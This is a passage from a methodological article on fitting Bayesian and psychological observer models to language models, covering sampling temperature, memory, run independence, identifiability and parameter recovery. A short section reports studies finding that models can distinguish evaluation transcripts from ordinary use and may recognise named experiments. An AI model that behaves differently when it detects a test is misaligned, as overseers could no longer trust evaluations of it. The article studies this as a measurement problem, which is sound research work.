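The spread of the token probabilities may still represent uncertainty about the marker's position, as when a model gives 45% to 0.8 and 25% to 0.7. Similarly, a weather program can forecast a 30% chance of rain even though it produces the same forecast every time it runs on the same data. In the human model, one source of noise causes both the scatter and the reliance on the prior. In a language model at temperature zero, blurring an image could increase reliance on earlier trials without adding any scatter. Evidence for precision weighting therefore has to come from average answers or token probabilities. The probabilities have to be interpreted carefully, because they also reflect uncertainty about how to write the answer, such as 0.7 or 0.70.

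A study of choices provides some evidence that fitted parameters depend on the sampler. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a two-armed bandit, a game in which the subject repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of reward. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials, and the researchers repeated it under four sampling settings. They fitted a model with two parameters. The learning rate determines how far each outcome moves the estimated value V of the chosen option. The inverse temperature τ determines how consistently the subject picks the option with the higher value:

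P(Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ (V_Y − V_X)))

This formula has the same form as the sampler's. If the token scores for the two options differ by β times the difference in value, sampling at temperature T gives τ = β / T. The fitted τ then depends on both the network, through β, and the experimental setting T.

When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, τ was close to 5, the highest value the fit allowed, in nearly every setting. For Gemini-2.5 at temperature 2, it was about 0.93. If the estimated values of the two options differ by 0.5, that drop in τ lowers the probability of choosing the better one from 92% to 61%. Gemini's average reward per run also fell, from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid outputs, which occurred about 2% of the time, but two invalid answers per run cannot directly account for 24 lost rewards.

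Wang and colleagues emphasise how little the sampling settings mattered. Learning rates were low throughout, with group values between 0.09 and 0.33. However, the upper limit on τ could hide a large effect of temperature. If β were 20, τ would be 20 at temperature 1 and 10 at temperature 2, but the fit would report roughly 5 for both. Two of the four settings also restricted sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach 50%. With only two valid answers, this almost always leaves a single token, so temperature then makes no difference. The study therefore shows that the results depend strongly on the sampler in one condition, but it tests this only weakly in the others.

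Wording is another source of scatter. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates it from sampling by asking a model each question with 10 random seeds in one wording, and then in 30 wordings at temperature zero. The same design would work for line lengths. In creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in output to sampling within a model. Averaging over more runs reduces this variance. It doesn't remove the effect of a fixed temperature, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out, so researchers need to repeat the fit at several temperatures. If a model's token scores are available, they can also avoid sampling altogether. Cacioli (2026) did this in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*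 by running comparison tasks at temperature zero and recording the token scores for each answer.

### Memory

Recent trials may influence a language model more than older ones even when its prompt lists every recent trial exactly. Fading memory is an obvious candidate explanation for this pattern in a person but a poor one for the model, which may instead give more weight to lines near the end of the prompt, copy its latest answers, or treat recent stimuli as better evidence.

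The prompts in the bandit study listed all earlier choices and outcomes, and no estimated value persisted in the network between trials. A low fitted learning rate therefore describes how strongly a choice depends on each listed trial, and is not evidence that something inside the model changes slowly.

A model that has the exact text may still use it incorrectly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play strategic games against computer opponents. In comprehension checks, models of different sizes differed in how accurately they retrieved information about the task. The researchers gave the language models, but not the people, a list of the last 10 trials as a rough equivalent of working memory, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven.

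Researchers can present a language model with the same final trial after many different histories, which is impossible with people. BayesBench includes a condition that reverses the order of the stimuli. A more targeted test would rearrange only the history and keep the current stimulus fixed. In the four-trial example from the previous section, the sequential observer's last estimate was 0.38, but it would be 0.48 if the first three markers appeared in reverse order. An observer that gives every listed stimulus equal weight would produce the same estimate for both orders. Replacing the model's earlier answers with the correct values would also show whether its estimates depend on the stimuli or on its own earlier responses.

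### Naivety about the experiment

Psychologists try to recruit people who don't know what an experiment is expected to find. For one of their games, Sohail and colleagues excluded psychology students and told participants that the opponent was a real person. Researchers can't screen a language model this way, because its training text very probably includes descriptions of central tendency and of the experiments that established it. A model that recognises the procedure might reproduce the expected pattern without making the inference that the pattern is supposed to reveal.

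Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much naming an experiment in the prompt changes a model's answers. The study adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants match line lengths after several accomplices of the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. When the prompt presented this as a routine task, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority in 120 trials. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the model followed the majority in 83% of trials. In some answers it gave the correct length and then switched to the majority's answer. With invented symbols in place of lines, naming the experiment raised conformity to only 39%. Two Llama models rarely conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

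These results do not show that a model recognises an experiment unaided, because the prompt named the experiment and gpt-oss-120B may have treated the name as an instruction to conform. Naming the task made little difference to anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. Whatever the prompt called the task, the anchor did not affect the same model's estimates for facts it had learned, but the model returned the anchor almost unchanged for invented quantities. Extrapolating from either case to magnitude estimation would be unwise.

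Models may also detect that they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of ordinary use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a random ordinary one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for six open-weight models, in which a simple classifier used the models' internal states to separate the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7.

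Neither result shows that a model changes its answers when it detects a test. But a long series of requests to locate a red marker is so unlike ordinary use that capable models probably recognize it easily as a test. Researchers can compare prompts that name the paradigm, leave it unnamed or give it the wrong name. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends stimuli that are very unlikely to be in the training data. BayesBench largely meets this standard because it generates most of its stimuli, but new stimuli don't remove a model's knowledge of the effect.

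A better safeguard is a design in which imitating the textbook effect gives the wrong answer. Suppose 80% of the markers are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4 and the rest between 0.6 and 0.8. The mean of all the markers is 0.38, while the middle of the range is 0.5. A subject that imitates a pull toward the middle of the range should lean toward 0.5, and one that averages what it has seen should lean toward 0.38.

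### The response scale

Jazayeri and Shadlen's participants could press the key at any moment, which suits an observer model with continuous response noise. Language models answer in number tokens and often round. If a perfectly consistent language model answers only in steps of 0.05, its answers can be off by up to 0.025. The fit will count these deterministic rounding errors as response noise with a standard deviation of about 0.014 (the step size divided by √12).

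Models also split numbers into tokens differently. Cacioli found that Llama-3 represents 25 of 26 test numbers between 1 and 1,000 as single tokens, while Mistral-7B splits all 26 into several. At the same temperature, Llama-3 would draw most of these numbers in one step and Mistral would draw them digit by digit. When a model writes 0.71 one digit at a time, an unlucky draw on the first decimal usually shifts the answer by about 0.1 or more, and one on the second shifts it by less than 0.1. Such errors need not form a bell curve. A histogram of repeated answers to one stimulus will reveal both problems.

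In tasks with fixed options, responses also reflect a bias toward particular labels or positions. In the bandit study, the models almost always began with planet X, which the prompt mentioned first, before they had any evidence about either planet. The fitted model starts both planets at the same value and has no parameter for position. It therefore predicts an even split on the first trial and attributes any later preference for X to learning and consistency. Swapping the names and their order in half the runs would separate the initial bias from these effects. Sohail and colleagues replaced the usual options in their rock-paper-scissors game with the letters J, Q and Z because earlier work had found that language models prefer some of the ordinary names.

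Some answers don't fit the scale. Ma and colleagues discarded them from BayesBench, but Wang and colleagues counted them as choices that earned nothing. Discarding them can distort a fit if they are more common for some stimuli than others. Counting them as failures adds losses to the history that the options did not cause. Bose's software at first classed refusals as unreadable answers because it did not recognise curly apostrophes. In a task about dividing points between groups, gpt-oss-120B refused 24% of the time in one condition but only about 2% when the prompt also gave it a personality, so the remaining answers came from differently filtered samples. Estimating line lengths is unlikely to provoke refusals, but researchers should still report the share of unusable answers for each stimulus and condition.

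### Runs and individuals

Studies of human observers often compare individuals, as Petzschner and Glasauer did with prior weights. Fifty runs of one language model are repeated measurements of a single subject, even though they look like fifty participants in a spreadsheet.

Sohail and colleagues encountered this problem in the inspection game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. They fitted a learning model to 67 people and to a group of 49 to 100 runs for each combination of language model and prompt. Among the people, fitted parameters predicted behaviour as expected. For example, people who took more account of their own influence on the opponent switched choices more often. The estimates were nearly identical from run to run within each language-model group. Some of the predicted relationships were still statistically significant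 in these groups, but the researchers concluded that the relationships were interpretable only for people.

Many such studies, including this one, use hierarchical fits, which assume that each subject's parameters come from a group distribution. In a simple case, the estimate for subject i is

estimateᵢ = (1 − h) × own fitᵢ + h × group mean

where h is the error variance of the individual fit divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between subjects. This is the same precision weighting that the Bayesian observer uses. Suppose each individual fit has a standard error of 0.06. If people's true prior weights have a standard deviation of 0.12, h is 0.2, and the estimates mostly reflect each person's own data. If runs of one model have a standard deviation of 0.02, h is 0.9, and nearly everything comes from the group mean. The group mean may be a good estimate for that model, but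 correlations across runs have very little real variation to work with.

Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to individual character. When both bandit options paid off equally often, the model chose one option at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of temperature-zero runs, favoring X in some and Y in others. A researcher who treated each run as a person might infer two personality types, when the same model had received different early rewards. BayesBench runs could diverge in a similar way, because each prompt contains the model's own earlier answers.

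Treating runs of a model as a population can reverse an effect seen in people. Bose asked copies of gpt-oss-120B to state a preference and estimate how many others shared it. People tend to overestimate agreement with their own views. The model underestimated agreement by 4 to 19 percentage points, but the "others" were further runs of the same model, which agreed with each other far more than people do. Bose regards the result as an artefact.

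Adding runs also does little to show how far a finding generalises. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating outputs from one model as independent participants inflates the effective sample size. Two hundred runs can give a precise estimate for one model with one prompt, but they are still a sample of one for claims about language models in general. To check whether runs differ by more than chance, a researcher can simulate them with identical parameters. If the simulated estimates vary as much as the real ones, chance is enough to explain the differences between runs.

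In a related procedure for rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues joined three language-model runs into each artificial participant, because each run faced only one opponent while each person had faced three. Regrouping the runs did not significantly change the fitted parameters. This supports the procedure, and is also what we would expect if the runs were interchangeable.

### Stability

A language model with fixed weights doesn't get tired or improve with practice as people do, so a saved copy is an unusually stable subject. A model accessed through a company's programming interface, or API, is less dependable because the company can change it without notice. Ma and colleagues list such silent updates as a limitation of BayesBench. If an update happens between two experimental conditions, the fitted prior weight may change because the model has changed. Sohail and colleagues collected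 their data between August and October 2025. They used dated versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but the name they give for DeepSeek's model, deepseek-chat, does not identify a version.

Researchers cannot switch off reasoning in some models, such as GPT-5 Mini in BayesBench. An observer model describes a short route from a reading to an estimate, but a reasoning model may calculate the answer in many steps on one trial and guess on the next. Reasoning can also complicate comparisons between models. Sohail and colleagues ran GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort at temperature 1, the only temperature OpenAI allowed, and the other models at temperature 0, so GPT-5's advantage could come from the model, the reasoning or the temperature.

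If a provider offers several reasoning levels, repeating the fit at each one shows whether the parameters depend on the level. Running the same set of trials at the start and end of data collection can reveal an unannounced model update, if the update changes responses to those trials. Open-weight models protect better against this problem because a researcher can keep the exact version and rerun the whole experiment.

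## Why a good fit does not single out one strategy

Several observer models may fit a language model's answers equally well, because observer models that describe different strategies can predict the same responses. This can happen even when a researcher has a saved copy of the language model, keeps every setting fixed and collects thousands of usable answers. More trials of the same kind do not help, since they only measure more precisely a pattern that all of those observer models predict.

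### One line, two observers

The linear observer predicts ŝ = a s + b, and the static Bayesian observer predicts ŝ = (1 − w) s + w μₚ. Their predictions agree for every stimulus if the slopes and the intercepts match:

a = 1 − w and b = w μₚ

Solving for the Bayesian parameters gives

w = 1 − a and μₚ = b / (1 − a)

Any line with a slope between 0 and 1 therefore has a Bayesian description. A slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0.15 correspond to a prior weight of 0.3 and a prior mean of 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. The Bayesian and linear observers both report 0.29 for a marker at 0.2 and 0.78 for a marker at 0.9. The Bayesian observer averages its reading, with a weight of 0.7, with a prior centered on 0.5, while the linear observer shrinks every reading by 30% and adds 0.15 without using a prior.

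The prior weight depends only on the ratio of the prior and measurement precisions, so it also does not determine how precise the subject's reading of the line is. Prior and measurement precisions of 300 and 700 give a weight of 0.3, and so do 3 and 7. The prior and measurement standard deviations are about 0.06 and 0.04 in the first case, and 0.58 and 0.38 in the second. The average answers are the same in both cases, even though the measurement is ten times noisier in the second.

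The prior mean is also hard to estimate when a subject is accurate. An error of 0.01 in the intercept shifts the inferred prior mean by 0.03 at a slope of 0.7, but by 0.5, half the length of the line, at a slope of 0.98.

These equivalences limit what the AIC can show. The linear observer has three parameters (slope, offset and response noise). The static Bayesian observer is usually written with four (two precisions, a prior mean and response noise), but only three combinations of them affect its predictions. Whenever the best-fitting slope lies between 0 and 1, both observers reach the same likelihood. Counting four parameters then makes the Bayesian AIC exactly 2 points higher, which gives the Bayesian observer 27% of the support, while counting three produces a tie at 50%. Both figures follow from the parameter count alone, so neither is evidence about the subject. If the slope falls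 outside that range, the linear observer fits better.

So the static observer cannot raise the factor evidence in BayesBench above 50%. Neither can its gain variant, because rescaling a line produces another line. The same reasoning applies to the logarithmic variants, except when the gain acts after the conversion back to ordinary units, which adds an offset that the logarithmic linear observer lacks. Only that variant and the sequential observer can raise the factor evidence above 50%. Ma and colleagues do not base their argument on such fits to a single unchanging condition.

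Fitting the sessions from all three overlapping ranges together partly solves this problem. Suppose the ranges are centred on 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the Bayesian observer's prior mean must equal the centre of each range, the model can predict all three lines with just a prior weight and a noise level. With a weight of 0.3, the intercepts must be 0.09, 0.15 and 0.21. A linear observer requires a slope, a noise level and three separate intercepts. If the answers follow the Bayesian prediction, the Bayesian AIC will be about 6 points lower. That result would show that the subject's answers shift toward the centre of each range, but not that the subject weighs precisions, because a fixed rule of moving 30% of the way toward the middle of the values seen makes identical predictions.

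### A Kalman filter and a running average

The sequential Bayesian observer predicts an influence of earlier trials, which a straight line cannot produce. But it has a simple rival of its own. Its gain soon settles, and its uncertainty P about the next stimulus is then the same from one trial to the next:

P = (1 − k) P + q, where k = P / (P + r)

Combining the two equations gives P² − qP − qr = 0, so

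P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

With process noise q = 0.5 and measurement noise r = 1, P is (0.5 + √2.25) / 2 = 1, and the gain is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. From then on, the Kalman filter follows the rule

ŝₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 ŝₜ₋₁

This is a running average with a fixed learning rate. A subject can follow it by answering halfway between the new stimulus and its last estimate, without representing noise or uncertainty. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions such a rule, called exponential smoothing, as an established alternative to a Bayesian learner in studies of human choice.

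Only the first few trials can distinguish the Kalman filter from a running average. If the filter begins with an uncertainty of 4, its gains are 0.80, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50, so by the fourth trial it is practically a running average. The running average also has fewer parameters, namely a learning rate, a starting value and response noise. The Kalman filter replaces the learning rate with q, r and an initial uncertainty, one of which is redundant because only their ratios matter. When both models fit equally well, the running average's AIC is 2 points lower if the researcher leaves out the redundant parameter and 4 points lower if the researcher counts it.

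BayesBench does not include a running average among its non-Bayesian observers, so a language model that blended each stimulus with earlier ones would count as evidence for Bayesian behaviour. Adding a running average would make the comparison much more informative, because a Bayesian observer would then fit better only if the language model's gain, the weight it gives each new stimulus, changed as Bayesian inference predicts.

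One version of the recency rule, in which the subject averages the new stimulus with its last answer, would produce different errors from the sequential observer. If an answer is 0.1 too high by chance, that error stays in the prompt and makes the next answer 0.05 too high. The sequential observer carries forward its estimate, which response noise doesn't affect. If the differences between the subject's answers and the observer's predictions were correlated from one trial to the next, that would suggest the subject was copying from the transcript.

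### Variability as a constraint

In other tasks too, average errors are consistent with several explanations. For example, people distort probabilities along an S-shaped curve, and *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) mentions several competing explanations: transformations of the log-odds, biases away from the ends of the response scale, and efficient coding. Response variability can help rule some explanations out, because a full Bayesian observer model has to explain both the bias and the scatter of the answers with the same measurement noise.

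In the human version of the static observer, the answers to a fixed stimulus have variance (1 − w)²σₘ² before any response noise. The prior weight also depends on the measurement variance σₘ²:

w = σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₚ²), so σₘ² = σₚ² w / (1 − w)

Putting this into the expression for the variance gives

variance of answers = w (1 − w) σₚ²

If the width of the prior is known, the slope of the answers therefore determines how much they scatter. With a prior weight of 0.3, and so a slope of 0.7, and a prior standard deviation of 0.153, the answers must have a standard deviation of 0.07. A subject with the same slope but a standard deviation of only 0.02 cannot be this observer, even though its average answers fit perfectly.

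If response noise is fitted freely, it can account for any scatter above 0.07, so the constraint becomes only a lower limit. The BayesBench observers lack even that limit, because their measurement noise adds no scatter and a prior weight of 0.3 is compatible with any amount of variability. Letting the prior's width vary has much the same effect, since some σₚ will always match the observed slope and scatter. Jazayeri and Shadlen avoided this in their timing study by setting the prior equal to the range of intervals they had used.

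*Shared perception is different from individual perception* (2022) illustrates this constraint in humans. Volunteers judged stimuli that averaged 10 cm in three conditions, labelled individual, mechanical and social. Central tendency was strongest in the individual condition and weakest in the social one. With a fixed prior, the Bayesian model would need a different level of sensory noise in each condition to explain this, but the relative variability of the answers did not visibly differ. The study concludes that sensory acuity and the visibility of the stimulus cannot explain the data on their own. A fit to the average answers alone would not have revealed this problem, because it could have given each condition a different prior weight.

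How to apply the constraint to a language model is less clear. At temperature zero the responses have no scatter whatever the slope, so the human version of the observer always fails, but only because of how the answers are sampled. A more suitable hypothesis might be that the token probabilities represent the posterior, the distribution over possible stimuli that results from combining measurement and prior. Sampling from it at temperature 1 would give answers with variance w σₚ², or a standard deviation of 0.084 in the example. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of T multiplies the variance of a bell-shaped distribution by T. At BayesBench's setting of 0.7, the standard deviation would therefore be 0.07, the same as for the noisy human observer. With that prior weight and temperature, slope and scatter could not distinguish posterior sampling from the noisy observer, but changing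 the temperature would.

### Combining different measurements

A second type of task can resolve an ambiguity that no amount of data from the first would resolve. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, show this for Weber's law. Whether a subject can discriminate two similar stimuli depends on how far apart their average internal responses are and how much those responses fluctuate. If μ(s) is now the average internal response to a stimulus s, and σ(s) its standard deviation, sensitivity is approximately

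D(s) = |μ′(s)| / σ(s)

where μ′(s) is the rate at which the average response changes with the stimulus. Weber's law requires D(s) to be proportional to 1/s. Zhou and colleagues give three quite different internal representations that meet this requirement:

| Average response | Standard deviation | Rate of change | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| log s | 1 | 1/s | 1/s |
| s | s | 1 | 1/s |
| (log s)² | log s | 2 (log s)/s | 2/s |

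The first two rows are the familiar explanations, a logarithmic scale and noise that grows with the stimulus. The bottom row describes a neuron whose spike count has a variance equal to its mean. There are infinitely many other explanations, because for any increasing average response, some noise level produces the observed sensitivity.

If the average rating of intensity reflects the average internal response, ratings supply the missing information. For many sensations, ratings follow a power law, μ(s) = s^α, with exponents from 0.33 for the brightness of a small target to 3.5 for electric shock. The average response then changes with s at a rate of α s^(α − 1). Sensitivity is this rate divided by the noise, and it is proportional to 1/s, so the noise must be proportional to s^α, the average response. Neither discrimination thresholds nor ratings are enough on their own to determine the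 noise.

Zhou and colleagues tested this approach on published thresholds and ratings for sweetness, saltiness, the loudness of white noise and of a tone, and visual contrast. They fitted a curve to the thresholds, combined it with one of four assumptions about noise, and predicted the ratings. The predictions were good for all five when the variance of the noise contained both a linear and a quadratic term in the mean response, a pattern found in sensory neurons. Simpler kinds of noise often did worse. The researchers adjusted up to three remaining parameters to fit the ratings they were predicting, which makes the test less strict than it sounds. They also assumed that people use their internal responses as well as possible when they discriminate.

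The same pair of tasks would be easy to give to a language model, which can rate the length of a line in one prompt and compare two lines in another. The assumption about ratings would be the weak point, because if a model favours round numbers, its average ratings reflect its writing habits as well as its internal response to the line. Not every additional task helps. Zhou and colleagues point out that comparisons between clearly different stimuli may depend only on the accumulated sensitivity between them, in which case the comparisons provide no new constraint.

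### Priors, losses and levels of noise

The parts of a Bayesian observer are similarly ambiguous. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) warned in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* that researchers trusted such models to recover hidden priors, likelihoods and loss functions, even though different combinations of these can produce indistinguishable behaviour. A loss function specifies the penalty for errors of different sizes. An observer that minimises squared error reports the mean of its posterior, while one that minimises absolute error reports the median.

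Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out when researchers can recover these parts from estimates of a continuous quantity. They considered losses equal to the error raised to a power p. If sensory noise is small and the same on every trial, an observer with power p₁ and one prior behaves like an observer with power p₂ and another prior:

prior₂(s) ∝ prior₁(s) × J(s)^((p₂ − p₁) / 4)

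Here J(s) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the internal reading distinguishes neighbouring stimuli. Suppose an observer has a flat prior and a squared-error loss, and J is four times as high for vertical lines as for oblique ones. A researcher who assumes the loss is the error raised to the eighth power will fit the data just as well but infer a prior eight times as high for vertical lines, since 4^1.5 = 8. This difference in the inferred prior would come entirely from the assumed loss.

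Varying the noise usually removes this confusion, because the competing observers predict different changes in bias as the noise grows. Hahn and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people reproduced the orientation of a pattern shown for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials from a single duration, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5, but with 2,000 trials from two durations the difference could exceed 20. The complete data favoured a loss function that raises the error to a high power, such as 8, over the squared error that many studies assume.

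They also identified an exception that matters for magnitude estimation. If discrimination follows Weber's law and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, varying the noise doesn't separate the loss from the prior. A short calculation shows why. On the logarithmic scale the posterior is a bell curve with centre (1 − w) m + w μ and variance w σₚ². Converted back to ordinary units, its median is exp((1 − w) m + w μ), and its mean is

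exp((1 − w) m + w μ + w σₚ² / 2) = exp((1 − w) m + w (μ + σₚ² / 2))

Reporting the mean is therefore the same as reporting the median with a prior centred σₚ² / 2 higher, whatever the measurement noise. With σₚ = 0.5, for example, an observer that reports the mean with a prior centred on 10 m gives the same answers as one that reports the median with a prior centred on 11.3 m. Petzschner and Glasauer's model of human distance estimates and the logarithmic static observers in BayesBench both have this form. Hahn and colleagues found the predicted ambiguity in human time estimates. In simulations, they resolved it by changing the distribution of stimuli so that the observer adopted a prior with two peaks.

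For language models, blurring an image is the obvious counterpart to a shorter exposure. But the theory does not automatically apply, because it recovers J from the overlap between answers to neighbouring stimuli, and in a language model that overlap depends on the sampling temperature. Hahn and colleagues show that ordinary, symmetric response noise can be separated from sensory noise given enough trials, but token sampling need not be symmetric. At temperature zero, there may be no scatter in the answers to analyse.

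### Recovering known parameters and models

A researcher rarely has a theorem that covers the exact observer model and design in use, but can run simulations before interpreting a fit. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, distinguish the requirement that different parameter values lead to different predictions from the requirement that a realistic amount of data be enough to recover those values. Parameter recovery tests both. The researcher chooses parameter values, simulates answers with the same stimuli and number of trials as in the experiment, fits the model to them and compares the estimates with the chosen values. For a static observer with precisions of 3 and 7, the fit might return 30 and 70 on one run and 0.6 and 1.4 on another, which would show that the data determine only the ratio of the precisions.

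*Statistical validation and full-sphere extension of a Bayesian model* (2026) tests whether fitting recovers the true parameters of a model observer that locates sounds. Recovered and true values of motor noise correlated at 0.97, with almost no average error. For the width of the prior, the correlation was 0.84, but the estimates were on average 19.9 degrees too large. Most of this error came from wide priors, which are already nearly flat, so widening them further hardly changes behaviour. Localisation measures computed from the recovered parameters still closely matched those computed from the true ones, so an observer model can reproduce behaviour well even when its estimated prior width is badly wrong.

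Recovery can also fail in only part of the parameter range. In simulations for *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), high sensory noise without action noise produced choices like those of a subject with high action noise, and the data then provided little information about the amount of sensory noise. When sensory noise was low, the fit slightly underestimated action noise because it counted some of it as sensory noise. Researchers should therefore test recovery at parameter values close to those they obtained for the language model.

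*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) models a subject that assigns a probability and a utility to each outcome and tends to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A sensitivity parameter α multiplies the differences in expected utility and so controls how strongly they affect choices. In simulations with a realistic number of choices, the fit recovered α well, but a change in the estimated beliefs could offset a change in the estimated utilities. A subject may choose an option because it thinks success is likely or because it values success highly. Adding choices with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but with the number of choices held constant, it narrowed their uncertainty intervals by less than 1%.

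Helzner's simulations also passed a common calibration test, which checks, for example, whether 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. A fit can pass this test even if the data are uninformative. If the data contain no information about a parameter, the fit returns the range of values assumed at the outset, and intervals drawn from that range are perfectly calibrated. Helzner also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, using sampling temperature to vary sensitivity. There was support for an effect in two of the four combinations of model and task, but not in the other two.

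Model recovery applies the same idea to choosing between models. The researcher simulates data from each candidate, fits all the candidates to each simulated data set and counts how often the model that generated the data is selected. On data from the static Bayesian observer, the linear observer would always tie with or beat it. Data from a settled Kalman filter would nearly always favour a running average. Hahn and colleagues ran this kind of check on loss functions and found that even 40,000 trials at one noise level did not always identify the correct function. Using four noise levels instead of one could help more than doubling the number of trials.

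### Fitting the wrong model to bandit choices

Parameter recovery assumes that the fitted model generated the data. With a language model this is almost certainly false, so it is useful to know what the parameters mean when the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues investigated this with bandit tasks. In the harder one, subjects chose 300 times among four options whose average rewards drifted. The researchers fitted a model in which a Kalman filter tracks the expected reward Q and the uncertainty S of each option. The probability of choosing an option increases with

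β (Q + φ S + ρ R)

where R is 1 if the subject chose the same option last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means random exploration, a high φ means a preference for uncertain options, and a high ρ means a tendency to repeat choices.

In simulations of 100 subjects, the fit recovered the group averages of all three parameters to within 2%. But Zhang and colleagues based the simulated values on their human estimates. In the four-option task, the estimates of φ for Gemini and DeepSeek were negative, far from the simulated average of about 0.88, so the simulations are weaker evidence that the fit is accurate for these two models, the subjects of most interest.

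They then fitted the model to three standard algorithms whose workings they knew. The upper confidence bound algorithm picks the option whose estimated reward plus an uncertainty bonus is highest. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each option from its current beliefs and picks the highest. The epsilon-greedy algorithm picks the option with the best record, except on a fixed share of trials when it chooses at random. None of them follows the fitted formula, but the fit still gave upper confidence bound a large φ, Thompson sampling a small β, and epsilon-greedy a β that fell as its share of random choices rose.

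Other results described the algorithms less accurately. All three appeared to tend to repeat choices, though none has this tendency built in. They repeat a choice because the same option remains the best until new rewards change the estimates. For upper confidence bound, the fitted β fell as the researchers increased the uncertainty bonus. Taken literally, a lower β means more random exploration, but the algorithm's rule for choosing has no such randomness. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their method a projection, because it finds the point in the model's parameter space that best matches the subject's choices without assuming that the subject works as the model does. On this reading, an increase in φ when a language model reasons before answering describes a change in its pattern of choices but does not identify the process behind it.

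Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, draw a stronger conclusion from a similar analysis. They fitted psychological models to five language models and 360 people, and interpret differences in the parameters as fundamental differences in cognitive processes. One task involved four decks of cards, of which C and D were equally good in the long run. People chose C and D about equally often, but each language model favoured one of them. The fitted model has parameters for learning, consistency, sensitivity to outcomes and loss aversion, but none for preferring one letter over another, so any such preference would distort the estimates of the other parameters. Such a preference is plausible, because the fitted model for another task included a parameter for colour bias, and Gemini and DeepSeek showed strong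 biases in opposite directions. The study shows convincingly that the language models behave differently from people, but the fitted parameters are not enough to support its claim about cognitive processes.

Looking beyond the overall fit can expose a wrong model. Suppose an epsilon-greedy subject chooses at random between two options on 10% of trials. It will choose the worse option 5% of the time, however large the difference in value. A model of the form used by Zhang and colleagues, using only its β parameter, can match this 5% error rate at a difference of 10 points by setting β to 0.29. It then predicts 36% errors at a difference of 2 points and 0.3% at 20. Plotting the error rate against the difference in value would show the mismatch.

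### Simulating behaviour from the fitted model

Model comparison ranks only the candidates a researcher has supplied, and all of them may be poor. A simple check is to simulate the whole task with the winning model and compare its behaviour with the subject's. This is more demanding than predicting one choice at a time, because the model builds on its own earlier choices and small errors can accumulate. When a researcher computes the likelihood, the model instead receives the subject's real history before every choice, so errors don't build up in this way.

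Sohail and colleagues ran this check for the inspection game, which had 150 choices between working and shirking. They required at least 97.5% of the simulated discrepancies to lie within 0.05 of the observed value. The table gives observed and simulated averages for people and for three language models with ordinary prompts. In the influence model, a player considers how its own choices affect the opponent, while in the reinforcement learning model it only learns which choice has been rewarded.

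| Group | Winning model | Share of trials working | Share of trials switching | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 0.01 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.05 / 0.59 | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.37 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | Influence | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.52 |

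For people, the simulation passed on all three measures. For DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, it produced a player that worked on most trials and earned considerably more than the real one. Yet reinforcement learning had outperformed the other candidate strategies for both, including one without learning. The likely reason for this mismatch is that DeepSeek's real history was almost all shirking, from which the reinforcement learning model could easily predict more shirking. In a free simulation, an occasional decision to work pays off, which raises the estimated value of working, and the simulated player behaves less and less like the real one.

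An even simpler rule, working at random on 1.4% of trials (DeepSeek's exact average), also fails. It would produce switches on 2.8% of trials, but DeepSeek switched on only 0.4%, so its rare decisions to work must have come in streaks or been concentrated in a few runs. The fits improved when the language models were prompted to predict the opponent's move before choosing, and the best-fitting models then reproduced most of the measures.

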